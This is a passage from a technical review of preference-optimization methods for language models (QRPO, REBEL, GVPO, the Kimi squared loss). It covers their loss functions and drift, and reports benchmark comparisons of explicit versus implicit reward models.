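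Developers can reshape the ranks and still compute Z with a one-dimensional integral. For instance, they could turn the ranks back into normally distributed rewards, but that would remove the cap. In early tests, the logarithm of the rank, which corresponds exactly to best-of-n sampling, worked slightly worse than the rank itself.

Preferred responses can still become less likely under QRPO. At β = 0.1, only the top 23% of reference samples should gain probability, and at β = 0.01, only the top 5%. In one of the preference datasets, the preferred responses had an average rank of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, the preferred responses gained probability after a brief dip, and the rejected ones lost it. At β = 0.01 and below, both lost probability, as the formula predicts.

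### QRPO's results on chat and code

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL. Their version of REBEL uses stored responses and a fixed reference policy, so it has the same loss as distilled DPO. They trained 225 models with each method, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The chat data came from UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air. A stronger Llama model had written the Magpie-Air responses.

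All four methods had access to the same reward model, ArmoRM, although DPO and SimPO used only labels. The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
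| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO comes first or ties for first in every row, but its lead over SimPO is small except in the second. Without the length correction, QRPO falls behind DPO on both Mistral rows, with 46.6% against 49.8% and 36.7% against 39.0%. (Matrenok and colleagues also report less length bias in QRPO and REBEL than in DPO and SimPO.)

These results are weaker evidence about ranks than they seem, because Matrenok and colleagues used only one reference sample per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one sample, the rank is either 0 or 1, depending on which of two responses scored higher. This makes it much like a DPO label, except that the comparison response always comes from the reference policy. More reference samples helped when the training responses also came from the reference policy, but made little difference on stored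 responses from a stronger model.

The best Llama run on Magpie-Air used β = 0.0003. At this setting, the implicit reward has a target of +0.002 for a response that beats the reference sample and −0.998 for one that loses. At the start of training, the loss therefore pushes a losing response down about 400 times as strongly as it pushes a winning one up. The policy learns almost entirely by making poor responses less likely, and the loss doesn't control which other responses become more likely as a result.

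Matrenok and colleagues found that with a small β, the models improved quickly and later got sharply worse. The best checkpoint of the Llama run on Magpie-Air came at step 160 of 764, as did the best DPO checkpoint. Using an exact partition function did not remove the familiar rise and fall, at least at the settings that gave the best scores. Matrenok and colleagues consider such small values of β unsuitable for training a general-purpose model.

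For code, they used LeetCode problems and scored each solution by the share of tests it passed. The starting model wrote 20 solutions to each problem, and these also served as the reference samples.

| Method | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

Matrenok and colleagues expected QRPO to do well here, because a pass rate is a natural score for a single solution and converting it to a label loses information. But DPO, which used only labels, beat REBEL, which used the full score gaps. DPO and QRPO were nearly tied on the validation problems, at 31.7% and 31.6%. QRPO led by 2.5 points on the test set, but that set had only about 110 problems, so the lead is equivalent to passing all the tests for about three more problems. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

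Ties are also a problem for the method on code. If all 20 solutions to a hard problem fail every test, each scores no lower than any other, so each has a rank of 1. The loss then pushes all their probabilities up. Matrenok and colleagues derive a corrected Z for scores with only a few possible values, which would leave these probabilities unchanged, but they did not use it in this experiment.

### Extreme scores

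Reward models sometimes give one response a far higher score than it deserves. Suppose that seven of eight sampled responses score very close to 0, and the eighth scores 10 or 100. With β or γ at 0.05, the methods aim for these shifts in the log-odds between the top response and the lowest one:

| Method | Top score of 10 | Top score of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled DPO | 200 | 2,000 |
| Value-based calibration | 60 | 60 |
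| Cal-DPO, labels only | 20 | 20 |
| QRPO | 17.5 | 17.5 |

In value-based calibration, the outlier also increases the spread, which cancels the effect of its size, so with eight samples no two scores can be more than four standard deviations apart. But a shift of 60 is still very large, and the increased spread shrinks the differences among the other seven responses almost to zero. Outlier scores don't affect Cal-DPO because it doesn't use them. If it used real scores as targets, as its definition of calibration suggests, an extreme score would have its full effect.

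QRPO has the tightest limit. It also caps the increase in the top response's probability at a factor of about 20, whereas Cal-DPO's target for a preferred response allows a factor of about 22,000. QRPO's cap applies to the optimal policy, but a network that shares parameters across responses can exceed it.

However, ranking limits only the size of an error. If the reward model scores a bad response highest, that response still gets the highest target. When Gao and colleagues posed the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", their small reward model preferred a sentence about a tornado to 99 other answers. With that reward model and β = 0.01, QRPO would train the language model to make the tornado answer about 100 times as likely. Ranks also don't measure whether the best response to a prompt is any good. If all the reference samples are poor, the least poor one gets the same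 target as an excellent answer to another prompt.

Ranks also become less informative as training succeeds. Once the policy generates better responses than the reference policy, most of them rank near 100%, so their ranks no longer show which are better. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in several rounds and replacing the reference policy with the latest model after each one.

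## Repeating the regression on the policy's own samples

As a policy trains on stored responses, its own responses become less and less like them. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by splitting training into many short rounds. In each round, the policy generates new responses, and a copy of the policy from the start of that round serves as the reference.

### One round of REBEL

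With π_t for the current policy, a round has four steps:

1. Sample two responses, y₁ and y₂, from π_t for each prompt in a batch.
2. Score both with the reward model.
3. Train the policy on these pairs with the loss below.
4. Use the trained policy as the new π_t and continue with other prompts.

The loss for one pair is

( (1/η) · { log[π(y₁|x)/π_t(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₂|x)/π_t(y₂|x)] } − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] )²

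This is the distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues with 1/η in place of β and π_t in place of π_ref. A larger step size η lets the policy move further in one round.

The change of reference makes a big difference over several rounds. Suppose η = 1 and y₁ scores 2 points more than y₂. The policy should then make y₁ about 7.4 times as likely, relative to y₂, as it was at the start of the round. If the same pair comes up in the next round, the target is another factor of 7.4, although their scores haven't changed. With a fixed reference policy, the policy would already have met the target.

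Gao, Chang and colleagues chose the moving reference because it allows stronger guarantees. They compare it with value-based calibration, which always measures change from the original policy. They argue that a policy tied to a fixed reference can move back and forth within a set distance of its starting point, and that it is hard to prove such a policy keeps improving.

Their simplest guarantee assumes that the loss reaches zero for every possible pair of responses. Then (1/η) · log[π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] equals the score plus a constant for each prompt, so

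π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(η · r(x, y)) / Z_t(x)

This is the update of mirror descent, a classic optimization method that trades off improvement against distance from the previous solution, measured here by KL divergence. With this update, the average score never falls from one round to the next, and if the scores are bounded, the KL divergence between consecutive policies is bounded too. After T rounds, the policy's average score is within a constant times 1/T of the highest possible average.

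But the policy with the highest possible score always gives the response that the reward model rates best, and the KL penalty in RLHF is meant to prevent this.

### How drift accumulates

Applying the mirror descent update T times multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(η · r) T times:

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(T · η · r(x, y))

The RLHF optimum has exp(r/β) in the same place. T exact rounds of REBEL therefore end at the optimum for

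β = 1/(T · η)

measured from the original policy. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GVPO++*, prove the same result for a related method, where n rounds with a penalty of strength β amount to one round with β/n.

The changes add up quickly in the earlier example, where A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the reference policy gives A a probability of 50%. With η = 1, one exact round raises that probability to 78%, two rounds to 92%, and ten rounds to 99.997%. Each round changes the policy modestly, but ten rounds together have the same effect as cutting β from 1 to 0.1.

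To limit the total drift, Gao, Chang and colleagues add a separate penalty in some of their experiments. They replace the score with

r(x, y) − γ · log[π_t(y|x)/π_0(y|x)]

which lowers the score of any response that has already become more likely since the start of training. With u_t for that logarithm, one exact round gives

u_{t+1} = (1 − ηγ) · u_t + η · r(x, y) + (a constant for the prompt)

If ηγ is between 0 and 1, each round shrinks the existing drift and adds new drift from the score. These effects balance when u equals r/γ plus a constant, which is the RLHF optimum with β = γ. The table shows the β that matches the policy after different numbers of exact rounds with η = 1.

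| Rounds | Matching β, no separate penalty | Matching β, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

So the squared loss controls how far the policy moves in each round, and only γ limits where it ends up. But real rounds are far from exact because each takes only a few training steps on a small batch of prompts, so the actual drift also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

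### Natural gradients and the regret bound

REBEL is also closely related to the natural policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method from 2001. Ordinary policy gradient methods move the parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest. The natural version corrects this direction so that the size of a step reflects how much the policy's outputs change. The correction requires inverting the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

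Gao, Chang and colleagues show that replacing the change in log-probability in the REBEL loss with a linear approximation, then solving the resulting least-squares problem exactly, gives the natural gradient step. In practice, REBEL uses ordinary gradient descent on the original loss and never builds the Fisher information matrix. The same calculation shows why pairs help when there are few samples. Each response's update depends on its score minus the other's, so if both score 8, the update doesn't push both up.

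Their main theorem drops the assumption of zero loss everywhere. Suppose that in every round the trained policy predicts score gaps with an average squared error of at most ε, on pairs sampled in the same way as the training pairs. Let μ be the distribution that supplies the second response in each pair. For any policy π\* that one might want to match, define

C = the largest value of π\*(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses

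With a suitable η, at least one of the T policies has an average score that falls short of π\*'s by no more than a constant times

√(1/T) + √(C · ε)

More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. If π\* produces some response 100 times as often as μ does, then C is at least 100, and the second term is at least 10 times √ε. If μ never produces a response that π\* produces, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

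The bound applies to the reward model's scores, so even a badly overoptimized policy could satisfy it. The proof uses a smaller step size for longer runs, with η proportional to 1/√T, but T · η still grows with √T. Without a separate penalty, quadrupling the number of exact rounds therefore halves the matching β.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Gao, Chang and colleagues tested REBEL on the TL;DR summaries with Pythia models of three sizes, each paired with a reward model of the same size. They used η = 1, γ = 0.05 and a batch size of 512 prompts. PPO and REBEL trained on the policy's own summaries, and DPO trained on the stored preference pairs. They also ran an iterative version of DPO that, like REBEL, uses new samples and a moving reference policy, but reduces the scores to labels. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones.

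| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward model score | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | Starting model | 24.9% | −0.51 | none |
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 |
| 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| 1.4B | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 |
| 1.4B | REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 |
| 2.8B | Starting model | 28.2% | −0.38 | none |
| 2.8B | DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
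| 2.8B | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| 2.8B | REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

REBEL beat PPO by about 3 points at both sizes, with slightly more drift. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the win rates varied by 1 to 2 points between runs. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL and PPO are tied, winning 78.1% and 77.6% of comparisons, while DPO won 68.4%. The PPO figure at that size came from another paper.

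The reward model scored the 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model slightly above PPO, but the DPO model's win rate was almost 14 points lower, and it had drifted more than twice as far. Models with similar reward scores can therefore differ greatly in quality.

The gap between REBEL and iterative DPO is harder to attribute to the scores alone, because the per-round penalty also differed in strength. Iterative DPO used β = 0.05, while REBEL's η = 1 corresponds to a β of 1.

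Changing η at 2.8 billion parameters had an odd effect:

| η | KL | Win rate | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.4 | 55.5% | 1.37 |
| 0.7 | 14.2 | 59.9% | 1.60 |
| 1.0 | 29.0 | 70.2% | 2.44 |
| 2.0 | 16.9 | 62.5% | 1.76 |

After the same number of rounds, the policy drifted less with η = 2 than with η = 1. That couldn't happen if each round were solved exactly, so the optimizer evidently didn't come close to solving each regression. In these four runs, more drift always went with a higher win rate, so none shows the drop in win rate that follows overoptimization.

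REBEL is also simpler to run than PPO. PPO usually keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network that predicts future scores. REBEL doesn't need the value network, and in the summarization tests it was faster than PPO and used less memory.

### Three rounds with Llama 3

In another experiment, Gao, Chang and colleagues ran three very long rounds. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which wrote five responses to each of the about 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback. ArmoRM, the reward model that Matrenok and colleagues also used, scored the responses. The policy trained on the best and worst of the five, then wrote new responses to the same prompts for the next round. They ran DPO on the pairs from the first round.

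| Model | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.3 | 22.9% | 22.6% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 44.9% | 41.6% | 8.11 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 34.5 | 48.3% | 41.8% | 8.13 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 30.4 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 8.07 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 30.0 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 8.01 |

After the first round, the Arena Hard score fell by 4.5 points, while the length-corrected AlpacaEval score barely changed. The uncorrected AlpacaEval score rose by more than 6 points, which suggests that the answers got longer. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 51.8 to 49.8.

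Gao, Chang and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted the training prompts, and they suggest a larger and more varied dataset. Overoptimization of ArmoRM is also possible, because they set γ to 0 in this experiment and nothing pulled the policy back toward the starting model. They don't report ArmoRM's scores or the KL divergence for the three rounds. If ArmoRM's scores had kept rising on new prompts while Arena Hard scores fell, that would have suggested errors in the reward model rather than memorized prompts.

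The step size η was 1,000,000 in the first round, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third. In the first round, a score gap of 0.1 sets a target of 100,000 for the change in log-odds. No policy could get close to that in one pass through the data, so the length of training limited the drift, as in NVIDIA's runs with Llama-Nemotron.

### Groups of responses

Reinforcement learning for language models often samples more than two responses to a prompt. Sun and colleagues extend the squared loss to groups of K responses. With a_k for the implicit reward of response k and b_k for its scaled score, the loss is

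½ · Σ_k ( [a_k − average of the other a's] − [b_k − average of the other b's] )²

As with pairs, the subtraction cancels the partition function. Up to a constant factor, the resulting loss is the distillation loss summed over all pairs in the group (six pairs for four responses).

Sun and colleagues show that, on fresh samples, the squared loss has the same gradient as REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a known reinforcement learning algorithm, apart from a constant factor. RLOO computes a penalized score, b_k − a_k, for each response. It then raises or lowers the response's log-probability in proportion to how far that score is above or below the average of the others. For example, if four responses score 3, 1, 0 and 0 and all the implicit rewards are zero, the weights on their log-probabilities are 2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33.

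This equivalence makes regression and reinforcement learning look much more similar. It also exposes a weakness of the moving reference: the loss can keep the policy close to it only after the first training step of each REBEL round. The policy and its reference are identical at the start of a round, so all the implicit rewards are zero and the first step depends only on the scores. With a single step per round, the method would be ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

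The KL version of RPO can also be applied to groups. It turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the group, does the same with the implicit rewards, and compares the two distributions. The weight on each response is the difference between its two probabilities, so it is at most 1 in size. For the four responses above, with η = 1, the weights are 0.56, −0.14, −0.21 and −0.21. The second response has exactly the average score, so the squared loss gives it no weight, but the KL version lowers its probability in favor of the best response.

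### On-policy training with a known judge

Sun and colleagues measured the benefit of fresh samples in the same experiment that compared the losses, where the judge also provided the training scores. They used four responses per prompt. In the on-policy runs, the policy generated its own responses during training, but the reference policy was still the fine-tuned starting model. The table shows win rates against the starting model on the chat prompts.

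| Loss | Model | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL version | 8B | 70.2% | 78.6% |
| KL version | 70B | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| Squared error | 8B | 60.1% | 77.9% |
| Squared error | 70B | 76.1% | 78.5% |

On-policy training did better than offline training in every row and on the AlpacaEval prompts. At 70 billion parameters, it reached these win rates with at most 16,000 prompts, while the offline runs used 120,000. The choice of loss still mattered. With squared error, the on-policy 70-billion-parameter model did worse than offline DPO, which had won 81.7% of comparisons.

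Several squared-error runs at 70 billion parameters also crashed, but none of the KL runs did. In the training curves, the KL version's score rose faster while its KL divergence from the starting model grew more slowly. The limit on its weights may explain the stability, since one extreme score can't dominate a training step.

Sun and colleagues then trained the 70-billion-parameter model for three rounds with the KL version, replacing the reference policy after each round. In the offline runs, the latest policy generated new responses before each round.

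| Round | Offline, chat | On-policy, chat | Offline, AlpacaEval | On-policy, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 85.7% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 92.2% | 93.8% |

By the third round, the large advantage of on-policy training had almost disappeared. Replacing the stored responses twice worked nearly as well as generating new ones continuously, and it is more efficient because developers can generate the responses in bulk. Repeated offline DPO improved the 8-billion-parameter model in much the same way, from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0% on the chat prompts.

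Either of two differences between the experiments could explain why these models kept improving while REBEL's Llama 3 model got worse on Arena Hard. Sun and colleagues used 100,000 new prompts in the second round and 50,000 more in the third, so their models had less chance to overfit the prompts. They also trained and tested with the same judge, so there were no reward model errors to exploit.

They also argue that replacing the reference policy is safer than training for a single round with a smaller β. The formula for the matching β shows that the two are equivalent when updates are exact. Their argument relies on developers testing several checkpoints between rounds and keeping the best one as the next reference policy. This sounds plausible, since a bad update in one round then doesn't carry over to the next, but they don't report a direct comparison. This selection also works only if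 the developers' tests can detect problems that the reward model misses.

### GVPO and mathematical reasoning

In *GVPO*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced group variance policy optimization (GVPO) as an alternative to GRPO. It applies the group loss with a moving reference policy, mainly to reasoning problems. The loss subtracts the group's average from both the implicit rewards and the scores, then squares the difference between the two results, so it equals the leave-one-out loss up to a constant factor.

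They prove that the loss has a unique minimum, which is the RLHF optimum relative to the current reference policy. This holds for samples from any distribution that can produce every response the reference policy can. The result is the group version of Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues, and it has the same limitation: the theory assumes full coverage, but in practice there are only a few samples per prompt.

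The theorem still gives GVPO a practical advantage in reusing old responses. GRPO corrects for old responses by multiplying each update by the ratio of their new to old probabilities. This ratio can become huge, so GRPO has to clip it, which biases the updates. GVPO doesn't need this ratio, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, held up when the training data mixed new responses with ones from earlier rounds.

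In the main experiment, Zhang, Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics with β = 0.1 and five responses per problem. They rewarded correct answers directly, so they needed no learned reward model. *GVPO++* adds comparisons, including one with GSPO, a later method related to GRPO. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of five |
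|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.7% | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| GRPO | 14.8% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| GSPO | 18.3% | 81.6% | 49.3% |
| GVPO | 20.7% | 83.8% | 52.0% |

GVPO also scored highest on the other three benchmarks, but this table has no error margins. With a smaller model and ten training runs per method, it led GRPO by 0.6 to 2 points, compared with an average of 5.3 points for the larger model. The advantage appears real but smaller than the main table suggests.

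An ablation shows that the squared loss restrains the policy even when the reference moves. Zhang, Hong and colleagues removed the terms that depend on the implicit rewards and trained only on each response's score minus the group average. Training went well at first but diverged after about 10% of the run. This version reached 73.0% on MATH500, compared with 83.8% for full GVPO. Each round had 1,024 problems in batches of 256, so the policy had moved away from its reference by the second batch.

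The test most relevant to human preferences is a smaller one in *GVPO++*. Zhang, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Reddit summaries, sampled responses from it, scored them with a public reward model, and trained one policy with DPO and one with GVPO. GVPO's summaries averaged 5.75 on the reward model, against 4.83 for DPO's. Three crowd workers compared 100 samples and preferred GVPO's 66% of the time, and three AI judges preferred them 60% to 75% of the time. In this test people did prefer the policy with the higher score, though the sample is small.

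Zhang, Hong and colleagues also use the method to train a small model to imitate a larger one. The score of a response becomes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the larger model and its probability under the reference policy. The reference policy then cancels out of the loss, whose only minimum is the larger model, so drift is no longer a concern. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 35.4% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.8% with an ordinary policy gradient. Part of this gain came from a correction for response length, and results were generally worse without it.

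### The squared loss in Kimi models

The developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2, language models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a squared loss that avoids pairs altogether. As *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) explains, they fit the mirror descent update one response at a time and replace the logarithm of the partition function with the average score:

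( r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ · log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] )²

Here r̄(x) is the average score of the current policy's responses, and τ takes the place of β. GVPO subtracts an average from both the scores and the implicit rewards, which removes the partition function exactly. The Kimi loss subtracts an average only from the scores, so it needs r̄(x) to be close to τ · log Z_t(x).

The average score is a more accurate approximation of τ · log Z_t when τ is large, which makes the step smaller. Suppose that a model solves a problem half the time and gets a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is 0.5. With τ = 10, τ · log Z_t is 0.51, but with τ = 0.1, it is 0.93. In the second case, the exact update would reduce the probability of wrong answers to 0.009% of its previous value, while the Kimi loss is lowest when it falls to about 0.7%. The approximation therefore reduces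 the probability of low-scoring answers less, an example of the implicit regularization in the paper's title.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this bias for other choices of the subtracted value. The exact update has zero loss if that value is the true τ · log Z_t, but other choices can move the minimum. A policy with a loss close to the minimum is still near the exact update, up to an error that depends on the choice. Frequent small rounds keep this error low, so the average score is a much better substitute here than in a single large step from a fixed reference policy.

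## Whether scores teach more than labels

All the distillation methods are based on the assumption that a reward model's scores are a better training target than the labels. But developers often fit the reward model to the same labels that DPO would use. What could a policy then learn from the scores that it could not learn from the labels?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) argues that a reward model's scores contain no more information about people's preferences than the labels it was trained on. The reward model is a processed version of those labels, and by the data processing inequality, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. Scoring new responses from the policy doesn't add any either. The paper also shows that if the policy and the reward model come from the same class of functions, offline training on the labels and online training against the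 reward model have the same optima.

### What a reward model can add

The inequality limits what an ideal learner could get out of the labels. Real training falls short of that limit, and a reward model can put the same information into a form that is easier to learn from.

Suppose ten prompts ask for nearly the same thing. For each prompt, one annotator compares a short answer with a long one, and seven of the ten annotators choose the short answer. DPO can drive all ten implicit reward gaps towards infinity, seven in one direction and three in the other. A reward model that treats the ten pairs alike will give each a gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85, in favour of the short answer. Nobody could tell from these scores which three annotators disagreed, but most of the lost information was noise. This smoothing would explain why Zhang and colleagues saw the clearest gain from distillation when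 30% of the labels were wrong.

Smoothing works only if the reward model doesn't memorize the three exceptions. That depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some patterns that fit the data rather than others. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* suggests that a reward model is often simpler than the best policy and therefore easier to learn from the same labels, even when both are networks of the same class. This advantage should be largest on tasks where judging an answer is easier than writing one.

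A reward model can also score pairs that nobody has labelled, which matters when some pairs are labelled much more often than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has only one parameter, and near the start of training its implicit rewards for the three responses can only take the form α, −α and 0. It therefore ranks the second response above the first only if α is negative. But if most of the labels compare the first response with the third, DPO makes α positive, and the policy prefers the first response to the better second one.

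Distillation on the same pairs also fails. When the first and third responses are paired ten times as often as each of the other two combinations, the squared loss is lowest at α = 0.4. When all three combinations are equally common, it is lowest at α = −0.5, which correctly ranks the second response highest. A developer with a reward model can create that even mix by scoring more pairs, but a developer with only labels has to collect more labels or reweight the few available.

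The objection fails completely if the reward model was trained on other data. Many of the experiments used ArmoRM or one of NVIDIA's reward models, which were trained on judgments outside the policy's training pairs, so their scores can contain new information. But the gain may come from the extra data rather than from distillation, since DPO can also benefit from that data by using labels taken from the same reward model.

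### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar responses

One can isolate the effect of inductive bias by training an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same labels and comparing how often each ranks new pairs correctly. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained on one preference dataset at a time, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

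On the held-out pairs, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments, so the two were about equal. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time, but the implicit reward's accuracy was only 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. The implicit reward was also less accurate when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when they changed only the responses, using new ones from Llama 3 8B.

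They then tested whether this affects a trained policy. After ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. The model then went through two more rounds of DPO on its own responses to new prompts. Its win rate rose to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the policy's implicit reward. Both reward models had learned from the same preference data, so this is fairly direct evidence that a separate reward model can help even if it adds no information. But both runs used labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether scores would have helped more.

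A larger comparison gave a less uniform result. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
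| UltraFeedback | The same, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics data | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models did better than the implicit ones when the content was familiar but the wording had changed. When the subject changed, they had no advantage, and those trained on UltraFeedback did about 10 points worse than the implicit ones on mathematics and code. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit models led by more than 10 points, though Lin and colleagues had found the two types about equal on held-out data. The size of the gap evidently depends on the models and training settings.

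Razin and colleagues trace the difference to the output layer. Suppose every response is a single word, only the output layer is trained, and "Yes" is preferred to "No" in a training pair. The output layer has a separate set of weights for each word, and the log-odds between two words depend only on the weights of those two. Training on this pair therefore changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No". The implicit reward gap between unseen words such as "Sure" and "Never" stays at zero, so accuracy on them stays at 50% however long training lasts.

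The explicit reward model learns a single set of weights, which it applies to the network's internal states. If the network represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", raising the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure". Razin and colleagues prove both results for one-word responses and frozen internal states.

With longer responses, the implicit reward can be worse than chance. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses, which were always preferred, and four disagreeing ones. Both types of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the responses were reworded, the explicit models still ranked them correctly every time, but the implicit models did so only about 2% of the time. This can happen because probabilities must sum to one, so making one way of agreeing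 more likely can make other ways less likely. Training on only eight distinct responses is an extreme case, and rewording had a far smaller effect with UltraFeedback.

Some researchers had blamed the implicit reward's lower accuracy on its double role, since the same network has to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues prove that a network can recognize correct answers without being able to write them. To separate correct from incorrect answers by a gap of δ, a policy never has to raise the probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a correct answer that starts out with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ can remain extremely unlikely.

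Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward models recognized them in new networks with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit models' 98.0%, but did not generate a single correct route when used as policies. This counts against the explanation that implicit reward models are less accurate because they must also act as policies. It does not rule out the suggestion in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a good policy is harder to learn than a good reward model, and Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain differences between policies trained with DPO and RLHF.

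On the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B model scored 55.4 on average, while an explicit reward model from the Skywork series, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 68.0. The two models were trained on different data, so the benchmark can't show how much of the gap comes from the type of reward model.

After distillation, the policy still expresses its rewards through word probabilities, so matching the score gap between two stored responses need not give the right gap between reworded versions of them. The explicit reward model judges new wordings better, but the policy benefits from this only through pairs that model has scored. Fisch and colleagues used only the original labelled pairs in their experiments, so they left much of this potential advantage unused.

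### Accurate scores can still be poor targets

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts two responses in the right order. A label records only that order, but a distilled policy also reproduces the size of the gap between the scores. For example, one reward model may score three responses 2, 1 and 0, while another scores them 2, 1.99 and 0. DPO would get the same labels from either. If the three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, distillation at β = 1 gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% with the first reward model, and 47%, 47% and 6% with the second.

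In RLHF, the spread of the scores also affects how fast the policy learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when the policy's own responses get nearly equal scores, however accurate those scores are. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the average variance of those scores. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer.

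To test this, they treated ArmoRM as the true judge and trained five reward models on its labels. The five models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They also made a second version of ArmoRM that separated responses less clearly but ranked them in the same order. The table shows three of the five trained models and both versions of ArmoRM, with scores normalized to a common scale.

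| Reward model | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

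Training with the altered ArmoRM worked less well than training with less accurate models. One of the trained reward models even raised the true score faster than ArmoRM itself did during the first couple of passes through the data. After one pass, the rise in the true score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, but these figures come from only a handful of reward models.

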